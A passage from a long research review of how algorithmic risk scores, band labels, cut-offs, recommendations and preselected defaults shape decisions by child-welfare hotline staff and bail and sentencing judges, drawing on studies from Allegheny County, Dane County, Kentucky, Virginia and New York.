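| Very low | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

Many of these figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Teams also chose when to use the tool, so the middle column may partly reflect which cases they wanted scored. The last column avoids that problem but still relies on the comparison between sessions. It uses only 22,792 records because many others lacked information about the supervisor. The last column also gives some reason to think that access affected higher-risk reports, since the estimate for the "high" band differs clearly from the estimate for "very low".

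The claim that access moved low-risk families from formal investigations to informal assessments has a similar problem. In the models with the most controls, the share of low-risk reports that teams sent for an informal assessment also fell.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects faded after the early months, although they give no estimates for separate periods. Use of the tool rose over the same period, so the effects did not fade because people stopped opening it. The researchers suggest that workers learned to anticipate the scores or began to disregard them, or that the model became less accurate. If workers learned from the tool, the comparison could understate its influence. Staff chose sessions to fit their schedules, so they could apply what they learned in the morning to an afternoon meeting, making the two groups more alike. The researchers consider this unlikely because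 each worker saw the tool only occasionally. They do not report whether the effect of the red band faded.

When teams could not see a score, they screened in very-high-risk reports about 11 percentage points less often than very-low-risk ones, though they opened formal investigations about 13 points more often. A rule to investigate every red report would therefore have changed practice substantially.

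### Labels and race in court

In the pretrial experiment by Zottola and colleagues, the wording of risk did not sway court staff, who chose between detention, release with conditions and release without conditions. However, the experiment did not test bands. Two of the researchers explain in the Policy Research podcast that participants saw only figures that corresponded to a low or high risk, not the words "low risk" or "high risk".

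The researchers also found no sign that the effect of the wording depended on the man's race, but the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Each participant read one randomly assigned description. If the researchers used every combination of race, risk level and wording, there were 16 descriptions with about 15 readers each. Comparing two wordings separately for each race leaves only about 60 people in each group.

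Participants in the experiment acted on the level of risk when the man was white, so they could evidently tell a low figure from a high one without a label. A "low risk" band label would make the figure easier to understand, but participants do not seem to have disregarded it when the man was Black because they misunderstood it. One of the researchers names racial bias as a possible explanation. Judges can also respond unevenly to explicit advice. Albright found that judges in Kentucky departed from lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

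Courts in Broward County, Florida, use COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 and classes 5 or above as medium or high risk. In 2018, the economist Bo Cowgill compared defendants around the cut-offs. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Cowgill points out that judges sometimes use the scores in bail decisions, and that longer "bailtime" affects defendants' later outcomes, including whether they reoffend. If so, a label that changes a bail decision could also change the outcome the score is supposed to predict.

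Cowgill's comparison has the same limitation as the hotline comparison, because the number changes along with the label. Cowgill's CV (2026) does not list the paper among the selected publications, papers under review or current projects, so a journal may never have reviewed it.

In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues studied sentencing in the same county using more than ten thousand court records from before and after it adopted COMPAS. After adoption, judges were much less likely to confine people rated low risk, and much more likely to confine people rated high risk, than they had been to confine comparable people before. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because of differences in their scores. The study compared sentencing before and after the whole tool was introduced, so it doesn't show what judges would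 have done if they had seen the same scores without bands. Other changes in the county could also have contributed to the results.

### Who chooses the cut-offs

A model can rank cases, but developers, agency managers or lawmakers have to decide where "high" should begin. Their decision depends on how they weigh one kind of mistake against another.

Suppose an agency treats a band as advice to investigate, and an investigation would prevent the harm that the score predicts. If p is the chance of harm at the cut-off, investigating just breaks even there when:

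harm of missing a case ÷ harm of a needless investigation = (1 − p) ÷ p

In the large Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 corresponded to a 14% chance of removal. Starting the "high" band there would imply that missing a child is about six times as bad as investigating a family needlessly, since 86 ÷ 14 is roughly 6. Starting it at 20, where the chance was 48%, would imply that the two mistakes are about equally bad. An agency that tells staff to act on a band commits itself to something like these ratios, even if it never discusses them. The calculation requires real probabilities, so it would not work with the raw outputs in Haim and Vaithianathan's county.

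The number of available investigators also limits the choice of cut-off. After the tool's introduction in that county, about 17% of the records were in the "very high" band, and about 35% were in "high" or "very high". Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could presume reports in both bands need investigating unless the team explains why not. Including the orange "high" band would double the number of children covered.

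A cut-off has more influence when it determines a default or a recommendation. In Allegheny County, the highest scores are "defaulted" to a screen-in (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*). In Kentucky, the line between moderate and high risk determined which defendants received a lenient bail recommendation.

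The choice of cut-off also affects who is harmed by mistakes. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants in Broward County. But among people who were not rearrested, it disproportionately labelled Black defendants high risk, as the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) explains. Such findings depend on which scores count as "high". *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* treats scores of 5 to 10 as high for this kind of analysis, which includes people the tool labels medium risk. A higher cut-off would wrongly label fewer people high risk, but would also miss more of those who go on to reoffend.

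Using different cut-offs for different racial groups can even out some of these differences, but it has drawbacks. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used data on 3,377 Broward defendants to model rules that would detain 30% of them, the share who scored 5 or above for violent crime. The paper estimated that detaining the same proportion of each racial group would fill 17% of the places in detention with relatively low-risk people and increase violent crime. Officials who set the cut-offs decide whether equal detention rates justify these effects, even if they keep a single cut-off for everyone.

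## Showing a recommended action alongside the risk

Many bail tools show judges both a risk band that describes the person, such as "moderate", and a recommended action, such as "release without bail". When a judge's decision matches the tool, it is hard to know which of the two influenced it. A randomised trial in Wisconsin measured the effect of showing both together, and a change of law in Kentucky made it possible to separate their effects.

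### How a framework turns scores into advice

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool developed with funding from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures. Court staff enter nine facts about an arrested person's age, current charge and criminal record. Software adds up points to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and flags people at elevated risk of a violent offence. The scoring is the same everywhere, and the assessment itself contains no recommendation.

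The recommendation comes from a separate set of rules called a decision-making framework, which each jurisdiction writes for itself. Local officials agree on what should happen to people with each combination of scores, given state law, the available staff and money, and how much misconduct they will tolerate. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the framework used in Dane County, Wisconsin. It recommended either a signature bond or cash bail of up to $500, $501 to $2,500, or more than $2,500. Someone who gets a signature bond pays nothing at release but may owe money later if they break its terms. The framework also recommended how closely staff should supervise the person after release.

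Two counties can therefore give different advice about the same person. If someone scores 3 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest, a county with plenty of supervision staff might recommend a signature bond with regular check-ins, while one with few staff might recommend cash bail. Frameworks can also include factors other than risk, such as the charge. In a sample framework from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency, only violent felony charges lead to a presumption of detention. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* warns that frameworks that give more weight to the charge than to the risk scores may be less useful for managing risk.

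In Dane County, the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them appeared on one printout, and officials did not always distinguish between them. The Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, saying he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The assessment had supplied only the scores, and the recommendation he followed came from the county's framework.

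### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab and the county ran a randomised trial of the printout. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. For even-numbered cases, the commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender each got the printout at the person's first hearing. For odd-numbered cases, the software stopped staff from printing it, so the commissioner relied on the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the incident, what the lawyers said, and any court records he looked up on his computer. Hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes.

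The trial compared the whole printout with no printout, so it cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from the effects of the scores or the criminal history. It also mostly measured one person's responses, because Commissioner Jason Hanson heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He told Greiner and colleagues that he started with the score for missing court and the record behind it, then checked for pending cases, then looked at the score for a new arrest. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected that it came from a debate about community standards and not from evidence.

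The recommendation was hard to ignore completely, though. Hanson often asked the lawyers to explain why their requests differed from the printout, and if a hearing was about to end without anyone mentioning it, a staff member usually brought it up.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Staff had calculated a recommendation for every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it, so the researchers could count how often his decisions differed from recommendations he hadn't seen. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts, which treat all amounts of cash bail as one category.

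| Framework's recommendation | Commissioner decided otherwise, no printout | Commissioner decided otherwise, with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| All cases | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

The commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation in about 76% of cases when he had seen the printout and 70% when he had not. The printout therefore raised the rate of agreement by only about 6 percentage points.

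Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report 705 signature bonds in each group and conclude that the printout had little overall effect on decisions. The table shows that the printout made the commissioner slightly more lenient when it recommended a signature bond and stricter when it recommended cash bail, so the two changes cancelled out in the total.

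The trial may understate the effect a little. Hanson said that as he got used to the tool, he became better at guessing what a missing printout would have contained. If he sometimes acted on those guesses, the tool also influenced some of the cases without a printout.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which also show modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the drop in signature bonds was matched by a rise in bail of $500 or less.

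The researchers found no consistent effect by race. In the interim data, white people with the harshest recommendation received signature bonds less often when the commissioner had the printout (34%, compared with 55% without it), and Black people with the same recommendation showed no similar drop. But Greiner and colleagues made so many comparisons that a few were likely to look significant by chance, and the final report found no change in racial fairness. Imai and colleagues also found what they describe as only suggestive evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

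### Whether the printout improved decisions

The selective labels problem arises again in measuring accuracy, because no one can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random allocation to solve part of this problem. On average, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the commissioner gave signature bonds to more of these people in one group, he must have imposed needless cash bail on fewer of them. The researchers could therefore estimate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the number in either.

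The researchers found no significant difference in the commissioner's accuracy. They also estimated that following every recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than his own decisions did. The best rule they found for when to show the printout was to show it only for people with relatively high scores and a violence flag, which reduced errors by just one percentage point compared with never showing it. These results are interim, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method.

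The final report found no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or days in jail either. In the printout group, 28% of people committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not sort people in Dane County by risk very well, and bail seemed to make little difference, since only about 5% of people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with low cash bail. If bail does make little difference, even excellent recommendations could not have changed these outcomes much.

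### Separating the advice from the score in Kentucky

Kentucky judges had access to risk levels before they received recommendations. Pretrial officers phoned a judge within 24 hours of an arrest, described the case and could mention whether the defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for people at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the method of calculating risk stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to estimate the effect of the recommendations in about 131,000 cases.

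The risk levels came from a checklist with a maximum of 24 points, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). A defendant with a pending case (7 points), an earlier missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13, which counts as moderate risk. If officers cannot verify that the defendant has sufficient means of support, they add one point. The total of 14 counts as high risk, and the recommendation no longer applies.

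That line reflected what legislators wanted judges to do. About 90% of cases fell below it, although judges had previously set no money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a line matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, compared with high-risk defendants. Part of this rise could have come from the risk levels, because the law also made it compulsory for judges to consider them. Albright therefore looked more closely at defendants near the line between moderate and high risk:

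- Before the law, defendants just below the line avoided money bail more often than those just above it, by 6.5 percentage points. The label differed between the two groups, and those above the line were also more likely to have a felony conviction.
- After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The label and the convictions still differed, but now the recommendation did too.
- The increase of 6.2 points is an estimate of the recommendation's effect, provided that judges had already been using the labels.

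To check how often judges had used the labels, Albright turned to the line between low and moderate risk, where defendants on both sides got the same recommendation. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label had its full effect only once judges had to consider it, they had been using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). In the other 20%, the label was new, so its effect has to be subtracted:

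effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − (0.20 × effect of the label)

The label's effect was at most 8.1 points, since 80% of it could not exceed the 6.5-point gap before the law. The recommendation's effect was therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40% over the 16% of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail.

A simpler check supports the result. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so a judge would have learned almost nothing from hearing that they were "low risk". Even so, the share of them who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

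The calculation near the line uses less than three months of data from before the law, so its estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. The Kentucky recommendation came from the legislature, and a judge who departed from it had to give a reason, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Some judges may have changed their decisions out of respect for the law, so a software company's recommendation might not have the same effect.

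Other changes in official advice have affected decisions. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases where officials had miscalculated the sentence guidelines recommended. The mistakes changed the advice without changing the crime, and they affected the sentences judges imposed. Albright also cites a 2024 paper by Hausman, who found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, which may explain part of the drop.

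The benefits in Kentucky were uneven because judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the state's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release.

### Young defendants in Virginia

A recommendation can change decisions without achieving its purpose. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, even though the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. This does not necessarily contradict Albright's results, which concern the type of bail, not time in jail. A defendant who would have paid bail goes home whether or not the judge requires payment.

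Virginia adopted its tool to send fewer people to prison, and uses it when judges sentence people for nonviolent felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool but systematically departed from its recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The 2019 version of the paper reports longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores.

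Age explains many of the disagreements. The Washington Informer reports that a defendant under 30 gets 13 points for age alone, while an older defendant who has been to prison at least five times gets only 9 for that record. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Racial disparities might have grown slightly, but the largest change would have been by age, with the incarceration rate for defendants under 23 rising relative to everyone else's.

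These overrides may have mostly reflected judges' views of blame rather than their predictions of risk. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend and still think youth makes the crime less blameworthy. The recommendation treats age only as a sign of risk, so a judge who also considers blame will sometimes depart from it even if the prediction is perfect.

The Washington Informer reports that after Virginia adopted the tool, Black defendants were four percentage points more likely than white defendants to be incarcerated, and their sentences were 17% longer. Without knowing how large these gaps were before, we cannot tell how much the tool contributed.

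### Why a recommendation might matter on its own

If judges treated a recommendation purely as information, Kentucky's recommendations should have had little effect on those who already knew the defendant's risk level. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a 2022 paper by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, offers an explanation. In their model, the recommendation changes what decision-makers stand to lose, because a mistake is worse for them if they went against the advice.

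A simple version for bail starts with a judge who has no recommendation. Let p be the chance that a defendant will commit misconduct if released, R the cost to the judge of releasing someone who does, and D the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well. The expected cost of release is p × R, and the expected cost of detention is (1 − p) × D. The judge releases the defendant when the first is smaller, which means when:

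p < D ÷ (D + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the judge releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 50%. A mistake made against the recommendation may carry an extra penalty, E, for example if a supervisor asks questions or a newspaper reports that the judge ignored a warning. The table shows what happens when D, R and E all equal 1.

| Recommendation | Judge releases if p is below | With these costs |
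|---|---|---|
| None | D ÷ (D + R) | 50% |
| Detain | D ÷ (D + R + E) | 33% |
| Release | (D + E) ÷ (D + E + R) | 67% |

Without a recommendation, a judge who thinks there is a 40% chance of misconduct would release the defendant. After a recommendation to detain, the same judge would detain the defendant, despite having learned nothing new about them. This judge follows the tool's recommendation for any defendant with a chance of misconduct between 33% and 67%. If the judge has important information that the tool lacks, that information may never affect the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that a tool should sometimes withhold its recommendation.

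Albright's explanation for Kentucky is slightly different. People notice when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but a needless detention stays hidden, so the judge rarely faces public consequences for it. A recommendation to release is therefore unlikely to make detention riskier for the judge, but it can make release safer because the legislature takes part of the blame for a bad outcome. In the example above, halving R would raise the limit from 50% to 67%, the same shift as in the bottom row of the table.

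This kind of influence is harmful if the judge was already weighing the two mistakes sensibly. If fear of blame was making the judge too strict, a recommendation to release could correct that.

Some evidence suggests that the prospect of blame affects whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright also describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a killing. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

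Judges may also follow a recommendation because it saves effort, or because they take it as a sign of what their colleagues consider reasonable. The evidence does not rule out either explanation.

### Describing a danger or telling people what to do

Experiments can vary the wording of advice while keeping everything else the same, which court studies can rarely do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Hammaad Adam, Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues reported an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Participants read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men in mental-health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or the police.

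Some participants got advice from an AI system that the researchers had deliberately biased against African-American and Muslim men. Some of them received an instruction to call for police or medical help. Others saw only a warning about a risk of violence and decided for themselves how to respond.

Without advice, participants treated the men alike regardless of race or religion. When the biased system gave instructions, both clinicians and laypeople chose to call the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased.

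A flag leaves people to decide how to respond, since a man who might become violent may still need a doctor more than a police officer. Having to make that decision seems to have protected participants from bad advice. It might also weaken the effect of good advice, so an agency with an accurate tool could lose some of the benefit by replacing its recommendations with descriptions. The participants also made quick decisions about invented callers, with no supervisor or public to blame them for a mistake, so the experiment cannot show how wording and blame would interact in a real office.

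### How often judges follow recommendations

How often judges follow recommendations varies widely, even within one city. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* reports on research by John Jay College's Data Collaborative for Justice, which analysed 251,917 New York City arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended unconditional release in 88% of cases. The table compares how often judges followed that advice with figures from Dane County and Kentucky, which are based on the counts and estimates above.

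| Cases | Recommended action | Judges followed it |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, misdemeanours | Unconditional release | 83% |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies | Unconditional release | 51% |
| New York City, violent felonies | Unconditional release | 30% |
| Dane County, with printout | Signature bond | 89% |
| Dane County, with printout | Cash bail | 52% |
| Kentucky, low and moderate risk, after the law | No money bail | about 46% |

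In New York, judges' release decisions also varied by borough and by the defendant's race. Judges followed release recommendations for nonviolent felonies 72% of the time in the Bronx, but only 39–43% of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. The tool recommended release for Black, Hispanic and white defendants at similar rates, but in violent felony cases judges released 43% of white defendants unconditionally, compared with 32% of Hispanic and 26% of Black defendants. The researchers did not observe the hearings, so they could not check what else the judges had heard about each case.

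Individual judges differ just as much. In the RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area explained some of the variation, but half was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judges. Judges with high rates of following the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low rates, and the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

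*Detention or Dissent* (Torres, Vaughn and Williams, 2025) reports that judges in one New Jersey courtroom often departed from the Public Safety Assessment, based on 330 observations of virtual detention hearings. The judges detained most defendants or released them under the strictest monitoring, including some the tool rated lower risk. They were more likely to depart from the tool if a defendant faced several charges or was already under monitoring.

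These figures don't show that judges in one place trust algorithms more than judges in another, because both the cases and the advice differ. New Jersey holds detention hearings when a prosecutor asks the court to detain someone, so the cases there are more serious than a typical day's arrests. A New York judge who attaches any condition to release has departed from a recommendation of unconditional release, whereas a Dane County commissioner could add conditions to a signature bond and still count as following the advice.

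The rate at which officials follow recommendations also depends on how far a framework departs from local habits. Dane County's *PSA Visualizations* (2021) shows that the framework recommended bail above $2,500 for 29% of people, but commissioners ordered it for only 6%. Kentucky had the opposite disagreement, with legislators wanting far less money bail than judges were setting. Officials in either place could have raised the rate by moving a cut-off closer to existing practice, even if no judge changed a decision.

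Following recommendations more often does not necessarily improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but in Dane County, following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

The override rate also doesn't show how much a recommendation influences decisions. Kentucky's judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it, yet the law changed as many as 15 of every 100 decisions in those cases. Dane County's commissioner agreed with the framework about three-quarters of the time when he had the printout, but having it raised his agreement rate by only about 6 percentage points. To measure a recommendation's influence, an agency has to find out what its staff would have decided without it. Dane County did this by calculating a recommendation for every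 case and showing it in only half.

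## Defaults, supervisor approval and the cost of disagreeing

A commissioner in Dane County could reject a recommendation by announcing a different decision. Overriding the tool at Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline takes more effort. For most of the highest-scoring reports, the software preselects "screen in", and a supervisor who wants to close the report has to change that selection and write a reason. This extra effort may stop supervisors from dismissing serious reports too quickly, but it may also discourage them from overriding the tool when it is wrong.

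### From a "mandatory" label to a preselected decision

From August 2016 to November 2018, call screeners saw a number from 1 to 20 on a picture of a thermometer. The number was the highest score that either of two models gave to any child in the report. The placement model estimated a child's risk of removal from home, and the re-referral model estimated the risk that someone would report the child again if the county closed the current report. In an example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Methodology, Version 2* (2019), one child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a sibling scores 7 and 11, so the screener would see a 15.

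A report was labeled "mandatory screen-in", which made investigation the default, if its placement score was 18 or higher. The number on the screen could come from either model, so two reports could both show a 19 while only one had the label.

The county had reason to want a strong default. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), staff had previously screened out one in four of the children the model would have sent for investigation. They had also screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those investigations led to a placement within two years.

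The second version of the tool dropped the re-referral model and, in some cases, replaced the number with words. The model was dropped partly because a high score could simply mean that relatives in a custody dispute kept calling the hotline. The county has since changed the rules again. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) gives the rules as of April 2024. If a report meets the conditions in the last row of the table, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects the matching decision. A supervisor can change either selection.

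| Rules | Default is to screen in | Default is to screen out | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2016–2018 | Placement score of 18–20 | None | Number on a thermometer |
| Second version, as published in 2019 | Score of 18–20 and a child aged 16 or younger | Score of 1–10 and all children 12 or older | Number on a green-to-red bar |
| As of April 2024 | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 | Score of 1–12 and all children 7 or older | Number |

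Suppose a report about an eight-year-old with no siblings gets a score of 12. Under the 2019 rules, the screener would have seen the number and no recommendation. Under the 2024 rules, the screener sees "low-risk protocol", and the report closes without an investigation unless the supervisor intervenes. If the child had a five-year-old brother and the same score, the screener would see the number instead.

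When the county published the 2019 rules, the high-risk protocol covered 24% of referrals and the low-risk protocol covered 4%. By design, 15% of children score 18 to 20, but a referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child, so more than 15% of referrals can qualify for the high-risk protocol. Half of all children score 10 or below, but the low-risk protocol covered few referrals, probably because most reported families have a child under 12.

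Replacing the number with words hides some useful information. Scores of 18 and 20 both appear as "high-risk protocol", but the difference could matter to a supervisor considering an override if risk rises as steeply at the top of the scale in Allegheny as it did in the Colorado county Grimon and Mills studied.

### How often the default stood

Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports a 61% concurrence rate for December 2016 to November 2018, which implies that staff overrode the default in 39% of flagged referrals. However, *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2018) found that supervisors overrode only about one in four mandatory screen-ins during the tool's first year.

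De-Arteaga and colleagues' 34% rate comes from much the same period as this lower figure, so the researchers probably counted different referrals. Chouldechova and colleagues' chart of decisions separates out families who already had an open case. Staff have no real choice about whether to screen in these families, so including their referrals would lower the override rate.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) excludes referrals where staff had no discretion, including those about families already under investigation. Between December 2016 and July 2018, staff screened in 63% of the remaining 1,494 referrals with the mandatory label, which implies that they overrode the label on the other 37%.

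| Source | Flagged referrals counted | Default overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | First year, possibly including families with an open case | About 25% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018, only where staff had discretion | 37% |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | December 2016 to November 2018 | 39% |

If about a third of flags left supervisors no discretion, and supervisors overrode 37% of the rest, the overall override rate would be 25%. A third is a large share, but it is possible. One screener told evaluators that active cases were "always high or mandatory".

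Supervisors would have screened in many of the flagged referrals without a default. Still, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the share of referrals screened out dropped sharply at a score of 18, which suggests that the label itself had an effect. But their evidence was a simple plot of decisions by score, and the displayed score could come from the re-referral model, so it did not exactly determine the label.

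Cheng and Chouldechova found that among flagged referrals, the score no longer had a statistically significant link with the decision. The estimated effect was larger than among other referrals, at 2.3 percentage points for each point on the score compared with 0.9, but it was much less precise because there were far fewer flagged referrals and they could only have scores of 18, 19 or 20. The lack of significance therefore doesn't show that supervisors responded to the label and ignored the number.

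All of these figures come from the first version of the tool, before the county introduced the protocols that require written reasons. For the newer protocols, the county states only, in its 2024 summary, that supervisors override the preselected decisions "regularly". The tool and the accompanying policy changes do not seem to have greatly increased the number of investigations. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports in its Phase 2 evaluation that the chance of screening in a discretionary referral rose by 2 percentage points overall after they were introduced.

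### What supervisors have to do to disagree

The tool's designers wanted the written reason to slow supervisors down and make them reflect. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors during two visits to the hotline, and found that workers saw little value in the process. Two of the supervisors made 14 screening decisions in an hour and a half of observation, or about one every six and a half minutes. At that pace, a reason that took three minutes to write would add almost 50% to the time each decision took.

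The text box was also supposed to let workers report scores that seemed wrong. One supervisor said there was usually no sign that anyone had read the feedback. Others got replies explaining why the score was right, which they found dismissive or even hostile. Some workers stopped giving feedback and believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on improving it.

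In a survey of 18 call screeners for Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), half said they were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. Fifteen had at least occasionally seen a score that seemed inaccurate, and nine said they told a supervisor when this happened. The survey took place in the tool's first year, when a software fault was putting wrong scores on some screens, so some of their doubts were probably justified.

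Supervisors also worried about how often they overrode the tool. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team held monthly meetings about overrides of the high-risk protocol. Nobody knew whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but workers sensed they had exceeded it in some months. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement.

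Agreeing with the tool also had drawbacks, because every report that a supervisor screens in creates work for a caseworker. One supervisor said that caseworkers had complained about investigations that the supervisor had also thought unnecessary. While the researchers watched, the same supervisor screened out a report that scored 13, partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. A call screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool.

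These interviews are good evidence that workers felt pressure, but they cannot show whether the monthly meetings reduced overrides a lot or hardly at all.

People sometimes override a recommendation even when they must give a reason. Kentucky judges, for example, often set money bail against the state's advice, but their reasons could be brief and did not have to persuade a supervisor or an analytics team. The burden of giving a reason seems to depend on how much people have to write and who will read it.

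Workers can also disagree in ways that leave no record. A call screener chooses which types of allegation to enter, and the model has used this information since 2018. One worker told Kawakami and colleagues that they tried not "to go super crazy on allegations" if they thought this would raise the score unfairly. If enough workers did this, fewer reports would reach the high-risk protocol and the override rate would fall, even though staff disagreed with the model just as often. The county told workers little about how the model worked to prevent such behaviour, but they experimented anyway, for example by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed.

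### Newer and more experienced workers

Newer staff might find it harder to disagree with a score because they have less experience to weigh against it. Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether experience mattered using 28,736 discretionary referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool's introduction, and as junior if they had started after its introduction and handled at least 300. There were 11 senior and 16 junior screeners, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

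The researchers compared referrals with similar families and allegations, and adjusted for the supervisor and the month. Each additional point on the score was associated with an increase in the chance of a screen-in of 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners.

That difference is real but small, and the gap in overall screen-in rates was larger. At a score of 5, the model implies that junior screeners' referrals were about 8 percentage points less likely to lead to an investigation than those of senior screeners. At a score of 20, the difference was about 4 points. Junior screeners followed the score more closely mainly in that they were less likely to investigate low-scoring reports.

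One possible explanation is that senior screeners learned to make these decisions without a score and still rely on the methods they used then. Another is that they handle different cases. Supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex referrals to experienced staff, and the data might not capture what made a referral complex. Temporary staff responded to the score about as much as senior staff did, so inexperience alone does not explain greater reliance on the tool.

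The results for flagged referrals also give no reason to think that newer staff are more obedient to the default. When the displayed score was correct, mandatory referrals from junior screeners were about 11 percentage points less likely to end in a screen-in than those from senior screeners. This estimate is of borderline statistical significance, and supervisors made the final decisions.

Cheng and Chouldechova measured how closely decisions followed the score, but not whether the decisions were good. Staff turnover could change how an office uses its tool even if the display stays the same. As senior screeners leave, fewer people will know how to assess a report without a score, and the researchers advise agencies to preserve that knowledge.

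### Who sees the score, and who gets the blame

The county hides the score from investigators because an ethical review warned about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. An investigator who knew a family had scored 20 might see an untidy kitchen as a sign of neglect.

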